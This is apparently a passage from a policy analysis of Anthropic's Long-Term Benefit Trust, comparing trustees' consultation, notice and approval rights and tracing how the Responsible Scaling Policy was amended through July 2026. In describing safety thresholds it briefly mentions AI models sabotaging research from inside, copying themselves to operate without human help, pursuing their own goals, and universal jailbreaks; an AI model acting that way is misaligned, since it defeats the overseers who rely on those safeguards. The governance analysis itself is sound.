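Financial Express does not break down how the Trust spent the money. Legal fees may have been a large share, since Anthropic was rewriting its charter that year. When Fontaine joined, he referred to the "LTBT team", which might mean that the Trust has employees or might just mean the trustees. As loops points out, the Trust does not have to make public filings about its agreement. Without a published budget or staff list, outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have their own technical advisers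 or depend on Anthropic's employees to explain the company's models.

### The dispute over expertise

Advisers matter more if the trustees are not specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust is a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds largely support that view.

In 2023, Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano most clearly had this expertise, having founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. None of the four trustees who joined after he left had made a career in that research. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it summarized the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and didn't mention AI safety. Financial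 Express reports that Anthropic's revised prospectus in November still listed AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise.

Anthropic says the mix is deliberate. In January it wrote that the Trust's composition reflects AI's future effects beyond technology and business, including on global health and international security. This is reasonable, since Bernanke has studied how economies cope with sudden shocks, which would be useful if AI put many people out of work. Cuéllar had co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, but the Trust no longer has his expertise.

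Stubbs restores some of the technical ability the trust lost when Christiano left. He helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". He has not specialised in AI safety, but he can probably tell a sound experiment from a weak one, which is a large part of judging a safety test.

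The lack of specialists among the trustees matters more when they advise on Anthropic's safety policy than when they elect directors. Electing a director mainly requires judging character and competence, and people who have run large institutions have plenty of practice at that. To advise on safety policy, the trustees need to know whether a proposed safeguard would work. Generalists can manage this with good advisers of their own, but if they have to rely on Anthropic's staff, they may miss the same mistakes the staff have missed. The directors they elected are unlikely to supply the missing expertise, since none of them comes from AI safety either.

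Filling the Trust with AI safety specialists would make it less independent, because the field is small and many of its leading figures work at Anthropic or know its founders well. Christiano, for example, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. One or two specialists among five trustees seems a sensible compromise between expertise and independence, and the seat still vacant in October gave the trustees a chance to appoint one.

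### Shared directors at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation takes a different approach to the conflict between knowing the company well and being independent of it. Its directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, but all of them except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the company reorganised.

OpenAI's shared directors receive the company's board papers and can question its executives at meetings, so they do not need an information agreement like the one Anthropic's trustees have. The overlap also gives Sam Altman a vote on who joins the body that oversees him, while Dario Amodei can only give the trustees his opinion of a candidate.

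Kolter's own position is a better model for Anthropic. He is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer, so he can hear about problems early without having voted for the decisions that caused them. Anthropic has not announced a similar seat for any of its trustees. Bernanke is to contribute to the company's economic research, which will give him a closer view of its work, but he would learn more about the directors he can replace by observing its board meetings.

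## Approval, consultation and notice compared

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The board had to consult the trustees before making the change, but the trustees could not block it. The kind of right trustees hold limits what they can do when a board wants to loosen its own rules, however independent and well informed they are.

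If a board wants to drop a safety test that its policy requires, trustees can block the change only if they have a right to approve it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the stations report in turn and any one of them can hold the rocket with a "no-go", without having to persuade the others.

The other three rights leave the decision with the board, but they differ in when the trustees learn of the change and what stays on record.

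| Trustees' right | Can they refuse the change? | Can they delay it? | When do they learn of it? | What stays on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | No | Before or after the vote, depending on the rule | The notice |
| Consultation | No | Briefly, while they form a view | Before the vote | Their view, if somebody writes it down |
| Approval | Yes | Yes, for as long as they withhold agreement | Before the change takes effect | Their agreement or refusal |
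| Appointment | No, but new directors may reverse it | No | This right alone does not entitle them to know | A change of directors |

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, before the listing, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic must log the differences and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may learn of a weaker rule on the day it begins to apply.

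The amendment clause sets no minimum period for consultation. It does not require the trustees to put their view in writing or the directors to explain why they rejected it. The unpublished trust agreement might fill some of these gaps.

In 2023, Anthropic's board had to approve changes "following consultations with" the Trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. That wording puts the consultation before the vote. The later wording, "in consultation with", could mean that trustees help with the first draft or that they hear about a finished one on the morning of the board meeting. Anthropic may not have meant anything by the change, but the older wording protects the trustees better.

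### The Trust's vetoes within the safety policy

The Trust has some approval rights under the policy, but not over the policy itself. They mostly concern Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the comments of staff who reviewed it, so the Trust has only a right to notice at that stage.

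If the "marginal risk" argument plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the procedure changes and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The argument is that Anthropic's own models add little danger because rival models pose similar risks anyway. A veto is well placed here because a company is most likely to use this argument when its models are dangerous and its competitors are going ahead, which is also when it has the strongest commercial reason to continue.

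The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting it, so an employee would probably decide whether the argument played a major role, and therefore whether the trustees' veto applies. The test is also narrower than one summary of the February version suggests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the veto as covering decisions "partly based" on marginal risk.

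Anthropic gave the Trust further powers on 29 April (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can require an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. It only has to consult the board about that choice, which reverses the usual roles of the board and the Trust. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on model training, tests and safeguards.

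Such a review is more useful when a report needs the trustees' approval, because they can wait for the reviewers' comments before they decide. The reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. With an ordinary report, the executives have already made their decision by the time the trustees see it, so a critical review may come too late to affect anything except the next decision.

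These vetoes have a serious weakness, because the board can amend the policy that contains them after only consulting the Trust. If the directors expected the trustees to reject a Risk Report, they could remove the approval requirement first. They would have to publish the amendment, and its purpose would be fairly obvious to employees and journalists, which might well deter them. But the veto then depends on the board's fear of embarrassment, which is weaker protection than a right written into the charter.

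The policy also entitles the board, but not the Trust, to certain notices about breaches. Anthropic must update the board every quarter on possible breaches that employees report, and must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The trustees may hear of a breach at a briefing or ask about it, but an automatic notice would be more reliable and would take Anthropic almost no effort.

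### What makes consultation more than a formality

A board can satisfy a bare duty to consult with a ten-minute call the night before a vote. Whether the call can affect the decision depends largely on its timing. If Anthropic's executives have already promised a customer a release date, accepting an objection to a shorter safety test means breaking that promise, whereas a month earlier it might only have meant changing a draft. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about organisations that log a genuine objection only after the decision. Such a record shows that someone listened, but not that the objection could have changed the outcome.

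Trustees also need the full papers on a proposed change. A summary by the people who want the change will probably contain their best arguments and leave out the doubts of the engineers who run the test. Anthropic already sends the Trust internal criticism of its Risk Reports. The amendment clause does not require anything similar for changes to the policy, where it would be at least as useful.

Written advice prevents later disagreement about what the trustees said. It also makes them commit to a specific position that directors can answer, such as "we advise against dropping this test until a replacement has caught the same faults", rather than a vague "we had some concerns".

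The directors should then have to respond to the advice in writing. They could still reject it, but they would have to give a reason they were willing to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording whether decision-makers accepted, overrode or ignored a challenge. They also distinguish answerability, which only requires explaining a decision, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can have consequences. At Anthropic, the consequences could come from the Trust's power to appoint directors. If a director repeatedly gave poor reasons for ignoring good advice, the trustees would have a reason to choose someone else.

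Publication lets employees, customers and regulators react, and a company may fear their reactions more than its trustees'. Anthropic's trustees can comment publicly in at least one place, since the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. But the report is annual, so a comment on a policy change could appear many months after the change took effect.

If Anthropic published everything immediately, directors might stop speaking frankly to the trustees, and attackers could use information from some safety tests. A reasonable compromise would be to remove sensitive details from the trustees' advice and the board's answer, then publish both with the new policy. Anthropic could also publish some of the numbers that Rosenbacke and colleagues want from AI companies, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result, without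 revealing how its models work.

### A numerical illustration

A simple model, using illustrative numbers rather than data from any real company, can show how much each right might be worth. It is based on the agenda-setter model that the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, in which officials propose a level of public spending and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed alternative. The worse the alternative is for the voters, the more spending the officials can get them to accept.

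In this version the board proposes a safety policy and the trustees respond. Strictness runs from 0 to 10, and the present policy is at 8. The board would like to loosen it to 4, and the trustees only to 7. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and the level it prefers.

If the trustees have only a consultation right, they argue for 7 and the board adopts 4. The trustees' loss is 3.

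If the trustees have an approval right, the present policy stays in force when they refuse a proposal, so they compare the board's proposal with that policy. The present policy is 1 away from their preferred level of 7, so they accept anything from 6 to 8. The board proposes 6, the lowest level they will accept.

Now suppose the trustees have no veto but can replace the directors, and that the new directors would adopt 7, the level the trustees prefer. If the trustees consider the time and trouble of replacing directors as bad as a policy 2 away from 7, they will accept any policy within 2 of 7, so the board stops at 5.

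| Trustees' right | Policy adopted | Board's loss | Trustees' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Power to replace directors, at a cost of 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Approval | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The directors keep their seats in every row, so the power to replace them works here only as a threat. Its value depends on how much the trustees would lose by using it. If they would lose *c*, the board adopts 7 − *c*, or the 4 it wants if that is higher. When *c* is 3 or more, the board can safely adopt 4, and the power adds nothing to consultation. When *c* is 1, the power is exactly as good as a veto. When *c* is less than 1, it is better than a veto. For example, the board has to adopt 6.5 when *c* is 0.5.

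Anthropic's trustees would probably find it hard to replace directors over a policy dispute. In the model, the replacements have enough votes to adopt 7, but by Ortutay's count the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats. The trustees might fight the company publicly and still lose the vote. The board may therefore have little reason to treat the Trust's advice on a single policy change as binding.

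The value of a veto depends on the current policy. If the policy stood at 10, 3 above the trustees' preferred 7, they would accept anything down to 4, and the board could get exactly what it wants despite the veto. A strict starting point weakens the trustees' veto here because refusing would leave them with a policy they also dislike.

A veto also cannot make a policy stricter. Suppose the current policy were 5 and both sides still had the same preferences. Trustees with a veto could stop the board from lowering it but could not raise it. If they could replace directors at a cost of 1, the board would have to raise the policy to 6 to keep them satisfied. This matters in AI because a safeguard adequate for one model may be too weak for the next, and a company can let its policy fall behind by leaving it unchanged.

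### What the model leaves out

Consultation achieves nothing in the model because nobody in it changes their mind. Real advice is most valuable when the trustees know something the directors do not. For example, trustees might show the board that a safeguard it relies on does not work. If directors who had wanted 4 then wanted 6, consultation would produce the same policy as a veto, without a dispute.

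The simple version also assumes that the two sides know each other's preferences and costs exactly. Suppose instead that the board thinks the trustees' cost of replacing directors is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the board adopts 6, the trustees accept it in either case, and the board's loss is 2. If it adopts 4, the trustees accept it half the time. Otherwise they replace the directors and the policy ends up at 7, which is 3 away from what the board wants. The average loss is 1.5, so the board adopts 4, at least if the directors do not mind losing their seats. Uncertainty can therefore lead to open conflicts that never happen in the simple version.

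The model also assumes that a board of seven people has one preference, which is rarely true, and represents a safety policy as a single number, which can't capture its many parts. It covers only one decision. Trustees who expect more disputes might replace directors once, even if this seems to do more harm than good in that dispute, because future boards would then take their threats seriously.

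### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on appeals over individual posts, but its recommendations on the rules for billions of users are only advisory, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta and the board both publish records of how Meta responds.

Meta must reply publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations. It also publishes progress reports, which it and the Board agreed to change from quarterly to twice-yearly (Meta, 2025). By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response can be a refusal, so this total doesn't measure how often Meta follows the Board's advice.

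Meta has "implemented" 75% of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to the blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (mr-branding, 2025). The post attributes the 75%, which is the most recent overall figure, to a report that the Board published in December 2025.

That is probably too generous. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave a similar figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but this included work in progress and things Meta said it was already doing. The later figure may well use the same broad category. Recommending something Meta already does has not changed its behaviour, and work in progress may never be completed.

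The Oversight Board itself counts how many of its recommendations Meta has carried out. Its co-chairs wrote in the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that their method requires Meta to prove that it has done so. This is better than letting Meta assess itself, but the Board has an interest in a high total, because that is evidence that the Board is worth having. The total also includes work that Meta says it already does, and for that part the Board relies on Meta's own description.

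Meta's own list for the second half of 2025 looks much less complete. Meta gave the status of 89 recommendations:

| Status according to Meta | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

The 24% from Meta's list and the Board's 75% can both be correct, because Meta's list is much shorter than the full set of recommendations and probably leaves out many that Meta completed or refused in earlier years. The result also depends heavily on whether "in progress" counts as success, since adding those recommendations to the completed ones raises the share on Meta's list from 24% to 79%.

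Some of the advice clearly changed what Meta did. It adopted a recommendation to label content created or altered with AI. It also gave users more specific notices when it removed posts after governments reported them as illegal. Turner reported that, over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

These changes were useful, but fairly easy for a company of Meta's size to make. The total counts an easy improvement to a notice the same as a major change to the rules. The Board may also tend to recommend what it thinks Meta will accept. A high acceptance rate on such matters is weak evidence that an AI company would follow advice to hold back its most profitable model for three months.

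The public record on Meta's Oversight Board is still better than anything available for Anthropic's Trust. Outsiders can read what the Oversight Board recommended, how Meta replied and what both sides say happened next. If Anthropic's trustees advised against a change to the safety policy and the company's board made it anyway, outsiders might never know.

### Who must approve a change

An AI company's safety policy often doesn't make clear who could stop the company from weakening it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision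 or a veto.

Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a similar role, and the other eight companies scored zero on this point. The study covered written commitments, so a company with strict but unpublished procedures would score badly. It came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% figure may not apply to the current version.

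Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Anthropic keeps such a log. In its July 2026 entry, for example, Anthropic disclosed that fully unredacted Risk Reports now have to go to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth.

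The verbs in Anthropic's policy show how much the Trust's role varies between decisions. The wording below is from the July 2026 version, which calls the Trust the "LTBT".

| Decision | Who decides | Exact wording | Trust's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the safety policy | The board | "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | Consultation |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "promptly share their decision(s)" | Notice |
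| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the Trust | "explicit approval" | Approval |
| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's agreement | "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT" | Approval |
| Holding an additional external review | The Trust | "upon the LTBT's request" | Can require a review |

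## How Anthropic's safety policy has been amended

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had amended it eight times by July 2026, several months before the listing. Each time, the board had to consult the Trust but did not need its consent. Some amendments added safeguards or gave the trustees more power, while others removed commitments shortly before they would have become expensive to keep.

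### Nine versions in less than three years

The rule on who approves amendments has hardly changed. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) required "approval by the board of directors, following consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". The 2024 and 2025 versions kept both steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which must then be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses the same wording.

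Under that wording, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes, so directors who wanted to restore a rule that Anthropic had dropped would have to wait for those two to propose it. In practice, a board can tell a chief executive what to propose and dismiss one who refuses, but the trustees can't do either.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
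| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced many specific tests and controls with general requirements |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added new danger thresholds; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the required protection against theft by employees |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; dropped the pause pledge and introduced Risk Reports |
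| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Trust powers over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; reduced the number of staff who see full Risk Reports |

### The original pledge and the first revisions

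The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and similar models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

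Anthropic committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in which case Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

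Anthropic also said it might move a model to a lower level if, for example, defences against biological weapons improved, but not because another company had released something equally dangerous. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Version 2.0 followed a year later, after Anthropic had reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. Anthropic disclosed several small failures on its website. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these failures had created more than minimal risk.

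Anthropic then relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced the numerical safety margin with a general requirement to estimate how much a model might improve. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. It had closed a gap between its rules and its practice by changing the rules, though its reasons were sensible and it was better to disclose its failures than to hide them.

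Version 2.0 also reduced the number of decisions that would reach the board and the Trust. In 2023, replacing a test that had proved too cautious required a formal amendment. Anthropic removed the specified tests from the policy in Version 2.0 because the best ones changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Staff could then change a test without a board vote, and therefore without consulting the Trust.

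Anthropic's original plan included a central promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would know the next danger signs in advance. Version 2.1 dropped this promise in March 2025. Anthropic had decided that defining tests level by level added needless complexity because, in its view, dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

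Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog at the back of the policy. The summary on its website described "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still began with the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model less than two months later. By then it had described some of the abilities that would require ASL-4 protection, such as substantially helping a state build new weapons, but had left most details of that protection to a future update.

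### The security change of May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most would-be thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders its ASL-3 standard does not have to protect against. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, willingly or not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. All of the company's models were still at ASL-2 that day. Anthropic put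 the ASL-3 standard into force eight days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. An employee counts as sophisticated if they have continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Anthropic excluded these employees from the standard, although they would find theft easiest. The standard still covers employees who have no such access.

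Anthropic justified the change by citing the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that a model might help large numbers of people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Anthropic thought those people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also said that employees who could steal a model added little to the risk because there were relatively few of them. The second danger was that models doing AI research might sabotage the company's work from inside, which generally does not require anyone to steal them.

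The point about the number of employees is not very convincing. One thief could post the weights online, and a company cannot recall the copies people make, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is more likely. But its changelog did not include how many employees had access or could request it, so outsiders could not judge whether the number was small.

Critics objected mainly to the timing. Anthropic lowered a requirement about a week before announcing that it met the standard, and called the change a "minor revision". Companies write safety standards in advance so that the standards will still apply when they become hard to meet. The change could have an innocent explanation, since a security team doing its final checks may well discover that a rule is impractical or aimed at the wrong threat, and amending the rule openly is better than quietly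 ignoring it. But if a company can adjust a standard in the last week, the standard mostly describes what the company has managed to build, which defeats the purpose of setting it in advance.

Anthropic recorded the reasons for the change, but its changelog and web page don't show when the trustees saw the new footnote or what they advised. The Trust had only three members at the time, all of whom ran health or charitable organisations. They would have needed technical help to see how much depended on the definition of one adjective.

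### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to act if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If interim measures were not good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, and they did not depend on what its competitors were doing.

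Version 3.0 of the policy split Anthropic's old commitments into two lists. The first covered what Anthropic planned to do regardless of other companies. The second was more ambitious and meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" it on its own. The company kept a duty to delay in only two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models, which it defined roughly as those that could double the pace of AI progress.

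| Situation | What Anthropic committed to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until Anthropic's own measures are at least as good |
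| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, though Anthropic did not put it in those terms. It describes the situation that people worried about an AI race tend to have in mind.

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could get together. The danger from AI depends on every leading developer. If one stops to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the most careless companies set the pace, and the one that stopped falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, a pause by Anthropic alone could make the world less safe.

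This argument is serious, but it does not depend on anything that happened between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the first policy, and it considered then what to do if one of them behaved recklessly. It decided to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, when catastrophe was imminent, and after talking to governments. In February 2026 it applied a lower standard for relaxing the pledge. It did not claim that there was an emergency, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

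The old policy was also becoming harder to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, because the main requirements were ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The next threshold up required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop thieves working for a state.

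Some critics saw version 3.0 as a breach of the policy in spirit. They argued that Anthropic was always likely to change the policy once keeping it became too burdensome, and that following the correct procedure did not make the broken promise matter less. Anthropic can fairly reply that it never hid its intention to revise the document. But in 2023 it told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, such as a new safety level or a slightly different set of tests, and in its changelog it describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite".

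In return, the new version requires Anthropic to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it considers the danger from its models significant in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no safer. GovAI points out that this lets the company signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even as it decides to proceed. Although it would not stop the company that issued it, such a warning from a leading developer might do more to bring about regulation than a pause by one company.

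### What the trustees gained and lost in the rewrite

The rewrite changed the Trust's own rights as well, and not all in one direction.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the trustees receive | A report on each model that needed a full assessment, if the executives decided to deploy it | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| When they receive it | Before Anthropic goes ahead | Promptly after the executives approve it |
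| Who makes the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, unless marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who decides if it does | Not applicable | The board and the Trust must both approve the report |

The veto over decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk was a real gain for the trustees, though Anthropic needed it mainly because version 3.0 allowed that kind of argument. The trustees' loss of advance notice got less attention. Under the 2025 rules, trustees who read a worrying report could question the executives or call the directors they had elected before the model was released. Under version 3.0, they no longer have that chance with ordinary Risk Reports, and Anthropic does not publish one with each new model.

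By this time the trustees had also lost an older right, to receive quarterly reports. In 2023 the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report every quarter to both the board and the Trust on how well Anthropic was carrying out the policy, and list any deficiencies. Version 3.0 provides for quarterly updates on possible breaches, but only to the board.

Version 3.0 moved some of Anthropic's safety plans out of the policy and into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document containing goals for security, safeguards and research. Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". The company sends the roadmap to the board and the Trust, but the policy does not require the board's approval or any consultation before the company changes it. As in 2024, the amendment clause stopped applying to the material once it left the policy.

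Anthropic's running record gives little detail about version 3.0 for such a large change. The changelog entry for that version has two sentences, one of which refers readers to a separate explanation. The entry for version 2.0 lists about a dozen changes with a reason for each. Anthropic's web page links to marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the first three small revisions of version 3, but not for version 3.0, though that version was a complete rewrite and a comparison would have marked nearly all the text as changed. As in May 2025, neither the changelog nor the web page gives the trustees' view or describes the consultation.

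### Four more amendments by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next four and a half months. In version 3.1, it clarified parts of version 3.0 that readers had found unclear. For example, it explained that doubling the pace of progress meant progress in AI overall, not the productivity of individual researchers, which is much easier to double. It also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, it had gone slightly further, adding that it "would strongly consider" pausing when it had no duty to.

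Anthropic also made a less visible change to its rules for reviewing Risk Reports internally. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in a report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog for version 3.1 mentions a revision to the use of internal feedback, among changes that Anthropic considered mostly clarifications. The same people might still do the same work, but the policy no longer requires them to be separate from whoever wrote the report, and that separation is the main reason to trust an internal review.

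Version 3.2 is the clearest case of an amendment that strengthened the Trust. It gave the trustees their powers over external reviews. Version 3.0, 64 days earlier, had given them only the right to be consulted on the choice of reviewers.

The remaining two amendments mainly redefined danger thresholds. In February the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. From May the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which made the test stricter on Anthropic. But the model now had to "functionally substitute" for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which made the test looser, because a model can significantly help a team long before it can replace the team's best scientist. Whether the new definition is stricter overall depends on which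 part a given model meets first. Anthropic said it followed the real threat more closely.

In July Anthropic clarified what counts as the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses its threshold for automated research. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic excluded this case because it was looking for the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own development. A model could still cross the threshold by replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

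That definition matters beyond research because the same threshold determines which models are "highly capable". Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to those models, as does the automatic requirement for an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Raising the threshold therefore makes both commitments apply to fewer models, even if their wording stays the same. Trustees consulted on a technical definition would need to connect these parts of the policy to see that effect.

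### Does control of the board back up consultation?

Defenders of the arrangement argue that the Trust's right to be consulted should be considered together with its right to elect a majority of the board, which approves every change to the policy. If the directors ignore the trustees' advice, the trustees can choose different directors. On this view, a separate veto would add little and would put a part-time body in charge of the details of a technical document.

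The argument is more convincing in theory than when checked against the dates. The table below counts Chris Liddell as the Trust's choice, which is probable but not certain.

| Version | In force from | Could the Trust elect a majority? | Directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Not yet | 1 of 4 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | 1 of 4, or 2 of 5 if Reed Hastings had already joined |
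| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | 3 of 6 |

Of the eight amendments, only version 3.2, which gave the trustees more power, took effect while directors elected by the Trust were a majority of the board. The timing may be a coincidence, since the executives had to propose the change and a single case proves little. Version 3.3 took effect four days after the Trust lost its majority, so the board may have approved it before the loss.

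The trustees were partly responsible for the lack of a trustee-elected majority on the board, because they had been entitled to elect one since November 2024. If they were consulted about a bad amendment, they could also fill an empty seat before the board voted on it, provided they kept a list of people ready to serve. They would have needed the list because the policy sets no minimum period for consultation, and they took eight months or more to fill each of their first three seats.

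Three of the six directors might have been able to block version 3.0 of the safety policy in February 2026, because a tied motion fails. But by September the charter gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, a tie-breaking vote. If he already had that vote in February, he could have used it to pass the amendment, which he was one of the two people responsible for proposing.

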